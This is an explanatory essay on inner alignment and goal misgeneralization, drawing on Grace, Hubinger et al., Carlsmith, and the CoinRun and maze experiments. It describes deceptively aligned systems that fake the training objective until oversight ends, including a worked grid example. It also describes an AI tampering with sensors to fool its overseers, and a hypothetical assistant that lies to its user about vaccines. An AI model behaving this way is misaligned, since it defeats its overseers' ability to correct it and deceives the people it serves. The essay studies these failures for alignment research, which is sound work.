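# Does learning the right concept guarantee the right goal? Inner alignment and goal misgeneralization

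## Why compare learning human values to learning faces, and what does the comparison leave out?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can come out of training with a goal other than the one its training rewarded. This is the inner alignment problem. To train a modern AI system, engineers choose a score, and an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the system to raise it. The score depends on what the system does, and quite different goals can lead to the same behaviour. When circumstances change, the system may competently pursue a goal nobody intended, even if its training feedback contained no mistakes. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

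Machines have become very good at learning fuzzy human concepts, which is one reason to expect less trouble. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made this argument using the example of human faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Her post lists gaps in the usual case that advanced AI threatens human survival (an existential risk, or "x-risk").

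### Noses and boredom

Grace is responding to the claim that human value is fragile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to treat AI as a threat to humanity, argued in 2009 that the future could lose nearly all its worth if a single component of human values went missing. For example, a powerful AI whose values left out boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Grace answers that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet systems that learn to draw faces from photographs do not leave out noses. She shows eight unselected portraits from a website of computer-generated faces. Almost none of the site's faces look anatomically odd, though she once saw one made of neon green goo.

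Someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the actual plan in 2009, and that people kept this concern after deep learning, the training of large neural networks on many examples, had changed the plan. She also thinks that setting a whole component to zero is a strange test of fragility, because we learn little from it about small errors. She does not know how to describe a value system that is close enough to ours to come out of a lot of training but still disastrous, and wonders whether it would have a slightly different concept of justice.

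She describes the hope in terms of a distance, *d*, between the values people train for and the values the system ends up with. *d* need not be zero, since people's values also differ from one another. Training on a finite number of examples increases *d* because the system will learn the true values imperfectly. Training could also increase *d* by accidentally producing a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on its own.

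Grace isn't very worried about finite data. More data shrinks *d*, and if humans also learn their values largely from examples, the machine's errors may be about as large as the differences between people. She worries more about the pretender, whose real values could be almost anything, so she concludes only that *d* is plausibly very small if nobody creates such a system. The portraits provide no evidence about whether that condition holds, because a face generator has no values to hide.

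### What "the AI learned our values" can mean

The phrase "learning human values" covers at least three different claims. A system might *represent* human values, so that some pattern in its internal numbers tracks what people approve of. It might *judge* by them, deciding cases as a thoughtful person would. Or it might *choose its own actions* by them. A good con artist represents his victim's values in fine detail and could judge most cases as the victim would, but he doesn't act on those values.

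Here, a *concept* is something a system can represent or recognise, whether or not it acts on it. A *goal* is what the system's choices are actually directed at, which we can identify by observing what it brings about when circumstances change.

Behaviour in familiar settings is a poor guide to which of these one is looking at. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala recalls a conversation with someone very high on the psychopathy spectrum. This person believed until a rather late age that other people cried as a deliberate tactic to win sympathy. Treating everyone else as a manipulative player in a complicated game had worked well enough for them to be socially successful, even charismatic.

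The question of goals hardly comes up with a face generator, because all it has to do is produce pictures. The classic design trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a picture, and the discriminator guesses whether a picture is a real photograph. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can't tell its pictures from photographs. If the generator represents faces well enough to do this, it has succeeded, and it never has to use its knowledge of faces for anything else.

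Unlike a system that only recognizes faces, an agent, meaning a system that takes actions to bring something about, has to aim at something. Its reward measures its actions or their results, but doesn't determine what it aims at. Suppose a dog owner wants the morning newspaper brought in, and gives the dog a biscuit each time it delivers the paper. The biscuits are the *training objective*, the score that training pushes up. The paper always arrives in a blue plastic sleeve, so fetching the blue thing earns as many biscuits as fetching the newspaper. Blueness is a *proxy*, a feature that goes together with the intended goal during training but may not do so later. One morning the paper comes in a white sleeve, and a blue glove is lying beside it. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met afterwards, and the dog brings in the glove because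 it had learned to fetch the blue thing.

The dog could always tell a glove from a newspaper by smell, so it had the concept, and the owner never rewarded the wrong object. The failure was in *inner alignment*, the agreement between the training objective and the goal the learner ends up with. *Outer alignment* is the agreement between what the trainer wants and the training objective. It would have failed if the owner had given biscuits for any newspaper and the dog had started taking the neighbours' newspapers.

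Both names come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), who call the training objective the "base objective". They distinguish a system's purpose, which is what training has optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. They reserve "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers, their name for trained systems that search among options using an objective of their own. Many people now use "inner alignment" more loosely.

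Their own example has the same shape as the newspaper. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The two candidate objectives are:

- *O*<sub>base</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise
- *O*<sub>alt</sub> = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

Reaching the door and reaching a red object earn the same score in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may steer just as skilfully to a red object.

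This case is a problem for Grace's remark that *d* shrinks with more data. Ten million more mazes with red doors would not help, since the two objectives agree on all of them. A single maze with a blue door would help, but somebody has to think of including it. The red-seeking agent is also not pretending to have the intended goal. Even if we class its failure as a "finite data" problem, fixing it takes the right kind of data, and for human values nobody has a list of all the features that, like the doors' color, happened to accompany the intended goal in training.

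### The most face-like face

Some of Grace's readers doubted that a learned model of faces can reliably judge what is a face. They said that the most face-like image possible, according to such a model, won't look human. Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein took up the point two months after her post, in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). They argue that the portraits show AI can produce new samples of something that already exists in quantity, but people will also want AI to do things no human has managed, for which there are no samples. The obvious method is to search for whatever a learned model scores highest. This fails with current discriminators, because the image they score highest is not a face.

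This kind of search selects for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives its highest score to one plan in a billion, random sampling will almost never find that plan, but a search through all billion will return it first.

Jenner and Treutlein do grant Grace that some small errors are harmless, and a few lines of algebra show which. Let *U*(*s*) be the true worth of an outcome *s* and *U′*(*s*) the learned estimate, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let *s*\* be the truly best outcome and *s′* the one the estimate ranks highest. Then

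*U*(*s′*) ≥ *U′*(*s′*) − ε ≥ *U′*(*s*\*) − ε ≥ *U*(*s*\*) − 2ε.

So the option that the estimate ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one. But the proof needs the error to be small *everywhere*, and Jenner and Treutlein expect errors that are tiny in ordinary situations and enormous in a few unusual ones. In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors people use to watch it, so that all appears well. People who rate outcomes by what the sensors show will rate this one highly.

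That is a failure of outer alignment, because the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing, and it shows another difference from faces. Anyone can grade a portrait at a glance, but grading a plan means working out its consequences, and people can be fooled about those. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. The green goo face did Grace no harm, and the developers of a face generator can correct such failures as they turn up, but a powerful agent's rare failure might not leave time for corrections.

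Grace's defenders replied that the "most face-like image" test misdescribes the technology, because face generators do not work by maximising a discriminator's score. One defender set a well-known generator's random input to its most probable value and got a normal face. On this reading, Grace claimed only that learned models of faces omit nothing important, which can be true even if a search can find images that fool a classifier. Future systems might plan much as generators make images, by producing plans that resemble good ones.

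This reading of Grace seems right, because her point about faces concerns what a trained model leaves out, and she never mentions maximising a face score. But it only partly defends her conclusion. Someone who wants an outstanding essay has little use for the most typical one, and a system that must stay close to the typical sacrifices some quality for safety. How much the objection matters depends on how people build these systems and how hard they make them search.

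This objection may have limits. In an essay on Yudkowsky's picture of value, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the general argument behind it: two measures of value may agree closely over a limited range of options but diverge over a much larger one, so a top score on the slightly wrong measure is no evidence of a high score on the true one. Carlsmith does not think this argument is airtight, and wants to hear much more about when and why the measures diverge. He also notes that nothing in it is specific to machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups are similar people who think in similar ways, yet with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would empty it. Either many humans are catastrophic by one another's values, or the argument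 has limits that its general form does not show.

### Knowing and caring

In the other common reply to Grace, several readers said that a very capable AI will have an accurate model of human values, just as it will have an accurate model of chemistry. The worry was always whether it would *care* about those values and choose to act on them. On this view, face generators don't address the worry, since nobody doubted that a dangerous AI could tell what a face looks like.

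In 2008, Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of a category like "good" to a machine, when no set of training examples could fully mark them out. Grace's defenders pointed out that early proposals meant to train a model of human happiness and then install it as the AI's goal. Such a plan needs a good model early, while people can still change the AI's goal. What a superintelligent system later works out about human values would come too late to help. If examples can teach "good" better than people expected in 2008, one real obstacle has shrunk. But developers would still have to make the learned concept the AI's goal, and they can't learn how to do that from a portrait generator.

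Sotala had separated these steps before Grace wrote. He accepted that complex concepts might be easy to learn, because even an algorithm trained only to tell valid English sentences from invalid ones picks up a good deal about the world. He also accepted a point from Richard Loosemore, a critic of the standard thought experiments. An AI that was told to "maximise human happiness" and put everyone on a dopamine drip would be ignoring so much context that it would have failed far simpler tests long before. Sotala still defended a weaker claim, that human values are harder to "learn and internalize" than most other concepts. An AI might behave decently because people can still punish it, then stop once it becomes powerful, much as power is said to corrupt humans.

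Sotala contrasts this with an opposing thesis from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel holds that a system will very probably act on human values if people teach it those values consistently, through real interactions, while it grows from below human intelligence to human level, and if it has little computing power to spare beyond what their requests demand. Sotala doesn't refute this, and he describes his own arguments as less than definitive. Goertzel's thesis does at least address the right question, which is what a system will do with the values it has learned. The ability to draw realistic faces is not evidence about that.

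Jenner and Treutlein make the same distinction in passing. They write that an AI might know it is not doing what humans want, but that this knowledge will make no difference unless someone finds a way to make it pursue its own best understanding of what humans want instead of whatever proxy it picked up in training.

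## How can a system know its training objective without adopting it as a goal?

Training scores what a system does and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, accordingly, without ever inspecting the system's goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm that does this the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible systems for one that scores well on the training objective. If the system it finds also searches, guided by an objective represented inside it, that system is a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective is the *mesa-objective* (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). Many useful things have a purpose without searching for anything. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the only searching was done by its designer.

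If the mesa-optimizer finds the best behaviour for its own objective, two equations relate the objectives:

*θ*\* = argmax<sub>*θ*</sub> E[*O*<sub>base</sub>(*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>)]

*π*<sub>*θ*</sub> = argmax<sub>*π*</sub> E[*O*<sub>mesa</sub>(*π* | *θ*)]

*θ* is the parameters and *π* is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The first line picks the parameters whose policy earns the highest expected training score. *O*<sub>mesa</sub> appears only in the second line, so it affects the score only through the behaviour it produces. Two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour in training therefore earn the same score.

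In the maze where every door was red, the training data could not distinguish "reach a door" from "reach something red". Sometimes training fails to distinguish two objectives even though the data could. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the training objective rewards lamplight. Anyone reading the records could tell that the reward is for the light, because it arrives when the lamp turns on. But an agent that aims to press the button and an agent that aims to produce lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so they score the same.

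Developers could avoid this problem by selecting systems based on their internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues considered this approach in 2019 and judged the available methods too weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, still describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

### Why training might favour a proxy

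When two objectives score equally well in training, which one the system adopts depends on the inductive bias of training, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Hubinger and colleagues expect this bias to favour proxies, partly because a proxy saves computation. For example, evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but a child doesn't need to think about genes to avoid stubbing her toe. If she cared only about spreading them, she would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later.

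Proxies can also be shorter to describe than the real objective. Early humans could sense pain and food almost directly, but a goal of spreading their genes would have needed a built-in description of DNA, which they could not observe. Proxies may also emerge earlier in training because pursuing them takes fewer parts, and gradient descent, the usual base optimizer, improves each part of a network given the parts already there. To pursue a proxy, an agent has to know how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the real objective by way of the proxy, it must also know how the proxy affects that objective.

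A robot whose mesa-objective is to sweep dusty floors will clean well until it finds that it can tip the dust back out and sweep again. Another of the paper's imaginary robots has the mesa-objective of minimising the amount of stuff in existence, and it cleans diligently because it believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. If it learns that this is false, its behaviour gets worse. It stops cleaning, because the mistaken belief was its only reason to clean.

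### In the goal or in the picture of the world

Varied training should eventually include a situation where pursuing a proxy scores poorly on the training objective. A system that still scores well there must have information about the actual objective. Hubinger and colleagues think that, with enough training, the system may have to represent the objective in full. It could do so in two ways, a distinction they credit to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

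In *internalization*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the training objective, which the system then pursues for its own sake. In *modelling*, the training objective becomes part of the system's model of the world, and the mesa-objective can stay the same. Humans are a rough example of modelling, since biologists discovered that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, but few of them made spreading their genes a goal.

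A system can learn about its training objective from its inputs, much as the biologists did. Hubinger and colleagues imagine one that forecasts technology stocks. Data on the state of AI would improve its forecasts, and might also let it work out its own situation. It might learn more by considering why it keeps receiving these particular tasks. The system can also gain such knowledge through parameter updates, because knowing more about the objective helps it score well, whatever it uses the knowledge for. But an update may only improve its expectations about which tasks will come next, without making the objective part of its goal.

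The paper describes three ways in which a system could end up scoring well across varied training:

- An *internally aligned* system has the training objective as its own goal.
- A *corrigibly aligned* system has a model of the training objective, and its goal points to that model. In effect its goal is "whatever that objective is".
- A *deceptively aligned* system has the same kind of model and a different goal. It behaves as training rewards because it expects this to serve its own goal later.

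Hubinger illustrates the first two with examples from Christianity. Jesus values what God values, whereas Martin Luther values following the Bible. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power, doubts that the two differ. When Carlsmith values pleasure, he values what he represents as pleasure in his picture of the world, and he can't see what the alternative would be. Hubinger replied that he expects goals to work as pointers to concepts "essentially always by necessity", and that he includes the internal case mainly for teaching. If he is right, a system needs the correct concept to have the correct goal. But a deceptive system needs the concept just as much, because it has to know what behaviour to imitate.

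Corrigible and deceptive systems may therefore know the same things, and Hubinger and colleagues worry that training may produce the deceptive kind first. A system's goal can't point to its model of the training objective until that model exists, and by then the system may know enough to pretend to share the objective. A system that pretends successfully already scores well, so training puts little pressure on its goal, which "crystallizes". Even when the system slips up, the resulting update might improve its planning instead of changing its goal. Carlsmith is less sure that the goal would stay fixed. A goal that doesn't affect behaviour in training might drift, an objection he first heard from Grace, and a system that foresaw this would have less reason to pretend. Pretending also takes computation, because the system must keep checking whether to stop. This could favour an honest system,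 but no one knows how much extra computation pretending requires.

### When pretending pays

Hubinger and colleagues require three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The system's objective extends across parameter updates, so that what later versions of the system do matters to that objective.
2. The system can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
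3. The system expects the threat of modification to end, either because training will stop or because of something the system itself will do.

The example takes place on a 3 × 3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner, with corner A at the top left and corner B at the top right. The training objective is to reach A in as few steps as possible, but the agent's own objective is to reach B in as many episodes as it can. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first and second. If the agent has gone to B, training replaces its objective with the training objective. The agent knows all these rules.

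| Plan | Episode 1 (training) | Episode 2 (training) | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

With *m* episodes after training, an agent that goes to B at once still gets one visit, while an agent that waits gets *m*. Waiting is better whenever *m* is more than 1, however long training lasts. An agent that cares only about the current episode goes straight to B. An agent that doesn't know training will change it also has no reason to wait, and one that expects the threat to last forever gains nothing by waiting. The agent doesn't need to know which episode it is in. If it can't tell, its best policy is to go to B at random, with a probability somewhat above one half.

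The arithmetic is correct, but the example starts with an agent that already has the wrong goal and knows all the rules. It doesn't show whether training would produce such an agent.

### Do wrong goals outnumber right ones?

One argument for expecting a wrong goal relies on counting. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when the training data fit many objectives, only one of them is the training objective, so most systems that do well in training will have a different one. More varied training can rule out other objectives, but if an objective takes *L* bits to write down, about 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible objectives are shorter. The argument still appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to …*, a web page for general readers, with the example of an AI that has learned to paint a barn red but might have acquired a preference for smooth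 arm movements, approving looks or bright colours.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attacked a version of the argument from Carlsmith's report in which far more goals would lead a system to fake good behaviour than to behave well sincerely. They parodied it with the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If training covers 992 pairs, then 19,999<sup>99,999,008</sup> functions fit the training data perfectly, and nearly all of them fail on most other pairs. By the same reasoning, it seems the network should learn nothing general, but such networks do learn to add pairs that were not in their training data.

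Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance elsewhere. They did this by rewarding networks for poor results outside the training data. The resulting networks had parameters close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, so something about ordinary training keeps it from finding the bad ones. Belrose and Pope put the chance that faking arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

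Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that one should count parameter settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves many parameters free to take any value, so many settings produce it. Memorizing the training data constrains more parameters, so fewer settings achieve it. By this count, the network should learn to add. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, described counting and simplicity as two ways of looking at the same thing. He also said that a system capable of scheming could do well in training with almost any goal, by working out the right answers and giving them. For systems that can't scheme, he accepted that counting is negligible evidence of doom.

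The correction answers the parody of the counting argument, but whether wrong goals are more likely now depends on which goals are simple for a neural network. Carlsmith suspects that the differences in simplicity are tiny. Honest and deceptive systems both need concepts such as honesty and reward, so a goal adds only the parameters needed to point to one of them. With 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, about a million billion, a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, the label takes up one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. The DNA example depends on early humans having no concept of DNA, so it is weak evidence about a system that already has the right concept and only needs to point to it.

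Carlsmith also doubts that the number of possible deceptive goals is strong evidence that training will produce one. Suppose there were 2<sup>100</sup> deceptive goals for every honest one, and each training step could rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million. He still considers faking a substantial possibility, because so many goals could lead to it and he knows of no strong reason why training would avoid them all. He put the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

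*counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, compares the dispute to a geometry puzzle about an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle and a random chord drawn across it. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint. The puzzle has no single answer until you specify how to draw the chord, and "a random goal" is ambiguous in the same way. The post still allows that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the more the counting method differs from how people train AI.

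The parody also has a weakness, because its unseen addition problems are much like the ones in training. Passing them is like passing more mazes with red doors. Belrose and Pope cite research by John Miller and colleagues in which training results predicted test results well even when the test data looked fairly different. But a system can do well on many such tests and still fail on the one change that distinguishes two goals.

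### Does training produce search?

Hubinger and colleagues assume that the system contains an explicit search, and they use a toy model to explain why training might create one. The base optimizer has *P* bits of optimization to spend, where one bit halves the set of options. There are *N* kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. A system that performs *x* bits of search whenever it runs costs *f*(*x*) bits to find, and the base optimizer spreads the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation therefore receives

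(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Another bit of internal search adds one bit in every situation and takes away only *f*′(*x*)/*N* bits from each. The result is a net gain while *f*′(*x*) is less than *N*, so more varied environments favour search. The authors acknowledged that the model made many questionable simplifications. They offered human evolution only as an analogy, which they did not expect to survive close scrutiny, and said they did not know whether future systems would contain dangerous mesa-optimizers.

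Researchers have since found learned planning in small networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The researchers found internal patterns that stood for concepts useful in planning, traced how plans formed in them, and changed what the agent did by altering those plans. The agent's method closely resembles a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, following many paths in parallel. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also describes how a Sokoban network plans, and cites a 2024 paper in which Jenner and colleagues reported learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Hubinger and colleagues had thought a network would probably need to learn search for some games, including chess.

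A mesa-optimizer must also compare its plans against an objective represented inside it, and the 2019 paper assumes that search comes with coherent objectives. Belrose and Pope argue that search may not. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Given more plans to choose from, the system would pick ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would not start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

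## What happened in experiments where the reward was correct?

A trained system can pursue the wrong goal without being a mesa-optimizer. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. They left open whether their agents did any internal search.

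### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and scores 10 points only for touching a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't do well by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

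The reward was correct, since the agent received it for collecting coins and nothing else. But running right produced just as much reward in every training level. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

An agent running right will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how many it would hit if coins were invisible, and their agents hit more than that. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the difference was small. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, so the coin may have slightly influenced where the standard agent went. Even so, that agent could get stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

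Langosco and colleagues also investigated what their agent had learned to pursue instead of the coin. The agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Across 950 images from the game, the estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The researchers then built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times it got there. So one correct reward had produced two different proxies, "reach the wall" in the critic and "move right" in the actor. The researchers point out that an actor could learn a proxy like this even if its critic's estimates were all correct.

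Another agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the designer intended, because nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered.

A proxy can also be a means to the intended goal. In a game that rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each chest used up one key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

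### Losing the skill or losing the goal

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may simply flounder, which Langosco and colleagues call a failure of *capability* generalization. To tell this apart from goal misgeneralization, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, *τ*. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was a "device" that reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule and has no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

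*p*<sub>agent</sub>(*τ*) > *p*<sub>device</sub>(*τ*),

meaning that its paths are more probable if it has a goal than if it doesn't. The researchers tried this on scripted paths across a grid. The formula gave a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed to paths leading straight to the goal's old position, and about 7% to paths that mostly wandered. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. For CoinRun, the verdict rests on watching what the agent does.

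In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) offered a definition that covers any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. It adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally take this to mean that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would get the system to do the task well. If the system lacked that ability, its failure would not be evidence about its goal. The definition does not require the system to have any internal representation of a goal.

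The simplest example does not use a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights for price, stops and night flying that explain her past choices. Alice dislikes all three, but she dislikes stops most, and every choice in the data avoids a stop. The weights (−1, −5, −3) fit her choices, but so do (1, −5, 2), which give higher scores to expensive flights and night flights. An assistant that settles on the second set will book the worst flight on a new list. It is still capable of booking well, because changing the weights would fix it.

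### Following a bad guide

In one of Shah and colleagues' cases, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert, repeatedly lost reward, and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it could in principle have detected its mistakes.

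In a comparison test with its view turned upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Doing nothing usually scores about zero in this world, while skilfully following a bad guide scores well below zero.

Another case involved no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten sample conversations about sums such as *j* + *o* − 6, each with exactly two unknown letters. In the samples, the computer asks for the value of each letter and then gives the answer. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" before answering 8, although the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. It behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

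In other experiments, an agent trained on short games kept gathering shields after all the monsters were gone, and another became so good at cutting down trees that it destroyed the forest its reward depended on. Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT, an early chatbot that gave detailed advice on shoplifting, only as a possible case of goal misgeneralization. Its human raters were told to put helpfulness first, so their feedback may have favoured such answers.

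These cases show that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often it does. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to fail. They would like someone to estimate what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause this kind of failure when they change.

### Did any of these systems have the right concept?

CoinRun shows that a correct reward does not ensure the correct goal. The agent may never have learned to pick out the coin, since it could earn full reward without doing so. The critic's estimates suggest that it didn't, although the researchers' maps of which pixels influenced those estimates don't rule out that the coin mattered a little. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the agent had the concept of a coin and ignored it.

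The agent with the bad guide comes closer, because its inputs included evidence of its mistake. But it may not have understood what its penalties implied about the guide. Its guide in training had always been right, so it had never needed to use penalties to judge one. There is less doubt about Gopher's ability, since adding 6 and 2 is easier than the sums it got right.

Better evidence comes from looking inside an agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the top right corner. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 halfway through the network, whose activity tracked the position of the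 cheese. When they replaced the values in these channels with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork between the cheese and the corner changed in 40% of cases. It changed in 11% of cases when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing one of 32,768 internal numbers often sent the agent towards a spot the researchers had chosen.

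This network represents where the cheese is, and that representation affects its moves, but in some mazes the agent still goes to the corner. Its choice depends partly on distance. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted 82.4% of its choices using three measures of distance, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The question of whether its goal is the cheese or the corner may have no answer for an agent like this.

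Recent robot experiments offer even closer cases, though these robots learn by imitating demonstrations instead of by earning reward. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept a familiar scene the same but asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, four robot models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, even though simple classifiers could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activity. The classifier evidence is limited because the instruction names the object, so the classifiers may have detected little more than the name.

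In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues moved the requested object but kept the instruction the same. Five of six models reached almost exclusively for the place where the object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in only 42 of 200 trials, even though its internal attention from the object's name had shifted to the new position. The researchers then blocked two of π0.5's internal routes in turn, using a stricter count of successes that gave the unaltered model 29. Successes fell to 0 when they blocked the route by which the instruction acts through the image, and rose to 64 when they blocked the route that runs directly from the instruction to the arm's movements. The model had located the object and was using its location, but a habit tied to the wording of the request usually overrode that information. In the original scenes, the arm still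 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so tests in those scenes would not have exposed the conflict.

The clearest example of an AI that knows what its user wants but pursues a different goal is a hypothetical one from Shah and colleagues. An AI learns to arrange Alice's social life at a time when she always meets her friends in restaurants. When the COVID-19 pandemic begins, the AI knows that she now prefers video calls, but its goal is to schedule meetings in restaurants, so it offers her a restaurant table. When she says she'd rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. It uses its accurate concept of what she wants only to overcome her objections.

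### Putting the right situations into training

Just 2% of levels could largely correct the CoinRun agent's behavior, which suggests more varied training as a remedy. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to fetch coins from anywhere in the level. But a small share of informative levels is not always enough, and a simple calculation shows why.

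Suppose that a level is worth 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and that the coin is away from the wall in 1% of training levels. An agent that always fetches the coin averages 1. An agent that always runs to the wall averages at least

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99.

Ignoring the coin therefore lowers the average reward by at most 1%. Training rarely finds the best possible behaviour, and if it stops within 1% of the best, it may produce the agent that runs to the wall. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. When the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the training's margin of error, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy. The theorem establishes only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

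Their remedy is to train the agent to do well in the worst case instead of on average. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best achievable score minus the agent's own score. In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to make that highest regret as small as possible. The agent that runs to the wall has a regret of 0 on most levels but 1 on a level where it misses the coin, so the adversary will keep choosing such levels. If training reduces the agent's highest regret to at most ε, its average regret will be at most ε on any mixture of the same levels, however rare some of them were in training.

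Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated the goals in two of the games, and about 1% in the third, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun won't always be the right threshold. Regret-based training usually succeeded with fewer such levels. The best version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, but the researchers had given it the highest achievable score for every level, which developers won't normally have. When the method had to estimate that score from experience, one version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, because high scores were so rare in the informative levels that the adversary's estimates were too low.

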